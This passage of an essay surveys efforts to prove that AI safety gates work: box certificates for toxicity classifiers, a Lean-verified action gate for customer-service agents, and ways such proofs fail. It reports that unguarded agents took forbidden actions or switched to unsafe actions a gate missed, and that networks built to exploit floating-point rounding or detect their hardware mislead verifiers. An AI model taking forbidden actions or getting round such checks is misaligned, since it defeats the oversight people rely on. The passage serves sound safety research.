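His best reply is that a valid proof needs no labelled unsafe examples, whereas showing from data that δ is at most one in a million takes about 3 million of them. This advantage matters a great deal to an owner who has few unsafe examples, and it holds even though the lemma covers both kinds of gate.

He also argues that the two kinds of gate fail for different reasons. Under full overlap, no classifier can have a δ of zero and a positive TPR, however well it is engineered. The verifier's guarantee depends on whether L is large enough, which people can test and improve. That's a fair distinction if L is proven, but if L is estimated, the evidence is statistical again. In the main experiment, all 200 random changes from inside the ball were safe, which shows with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1.5% of such changes are unsafe. An optimiser's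 changes aren't random, so that figure may not apply to them.

### Proofs about guardrail classifiers

Proof methods can also be applied to the classifiers that screen requests to language models. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) tried this on three toxicity classifiers they had trained, built on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Nobody can list every harmful text, so they defined harm using the classifier's internal values. They ran 10,000 harmful prompts through the classifier, recorded the inputs to its last layer, and drew a box around those values.

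The last layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers and converts it into a score that rises with the sum. The lowest sum in the box is

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\; w_i u_i) + b,$$

where wᵢ are the weights, b is a constant, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the sides of the box. If even this point scores above the threshold, the classifier flags everything in the box. The calculation is exact and takes one pass through the weights.

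Every box failed for all three classifiers, including the sets of smaller boxes around clusters of prompts. The single boxes were bound to fail because the classifiers gave some of the 10,000 prompts scores as low as 0.002, far below their thresholds, and a box that contains a known miss can't pass. Running the classifiers on those prompts would have revealed the same failures.

Kezins and colleagues also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful prompts and calculated what share of each distribution the classifier would flag. That share is 1 − δ for the fitted population. Their ordinary test used 100 harmful and 100 benign prompts:

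| Classifier | Flagged, fitted population | Flagged, harmful test prompts | Accepted, benign test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 55% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-2 | 90% | 85% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80% | 100% | 97% |

They call the first column a probabilistic certificate, but it is only as accurate as the fitted distribution, and it is sometimes higher and sometimes lower than the test results. With a stricter threshold, BERT's certified figure rises to 100%, although one known harmful prompt still scores below that threshold. The stricter threshold also cuts the share of benign prompts accepted to 41% for BERT and 17% for GPT-2.

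The proofs cover only the last layer, not how the rest of the network turns text into numbers. A failing point in the box may not correspond to any text a person could write.

### What has to be specified before a proof is possible

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) cites a 2024 proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues for "guaranteed safe AI", which requires a model of the world, a formal definition of safety and a verifier that connects the two. For the robot, the simulator is the model and the rule against entering an obstacle is the definition of safety. Nobody has such a model or definition for requests about pathogens. A proof about the words alone can't establish that a request is safe if two people can send the same words and only one means harm.

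Rules about an agent's actions are easier to write down. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a gate for agents that do tasks such as issuing refunds and changing bookings. One rule requires that the customer has confirmed the exact exchange. They wrote the rules in Lean, a language with machine-checked proofs, and proved that the gate admits only actions that satisfy them. On a customer-service benchmark, unguarded agents carried out at least 33 forbidden actions, and guarded agents carried out none. The gate also gets trusted records, such as the customer's confirmation, that an attacker can't forge by planting text. These records are the same kind of extra evidence that raises the frontier for other gates.

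How many harmless tasks agents can still complete depends on what the policy permits. In a second benchmark, Sankar and colleagues let the agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom tasks, which rarely need changes to records, completion stayed at about 75% while the attack success rate fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

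A proof can't catch a mistake in the rules it relies on. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and identified specification as the bottleneck. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. In another study they cite, a gate stopped 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still finished fewer than one task in 20 correctly and safely, because they turned to unsafe actions the gate didn't catch.

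A proof's model of the world has to include the computer that runs the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified program that certifies image classifiers by comparing a margin with L times a distance, much as the ball verifier does. The program's proof assumes exact arithmetic, but real networks round their numbers. On ordinary networks, Murray found no false certificates for test images at the standard distances. After Murray altered one network's weights to magnify the rounding, at least 24 of the program's 9,549 certificates were false. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, used networks that detect features of the machine they run on to mislead every verifier they tested.

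Even with a perfect specification, some safe systems can't be proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem, which rules out any algorithm that correctly decides a non-trivial property of behaviour for every possible program. He concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing. That seems too strong for a gate, which can let a system keep changing by accepting only the changes it can prove safe. This lowers the TPR, because some of the changes it rejects are safe.
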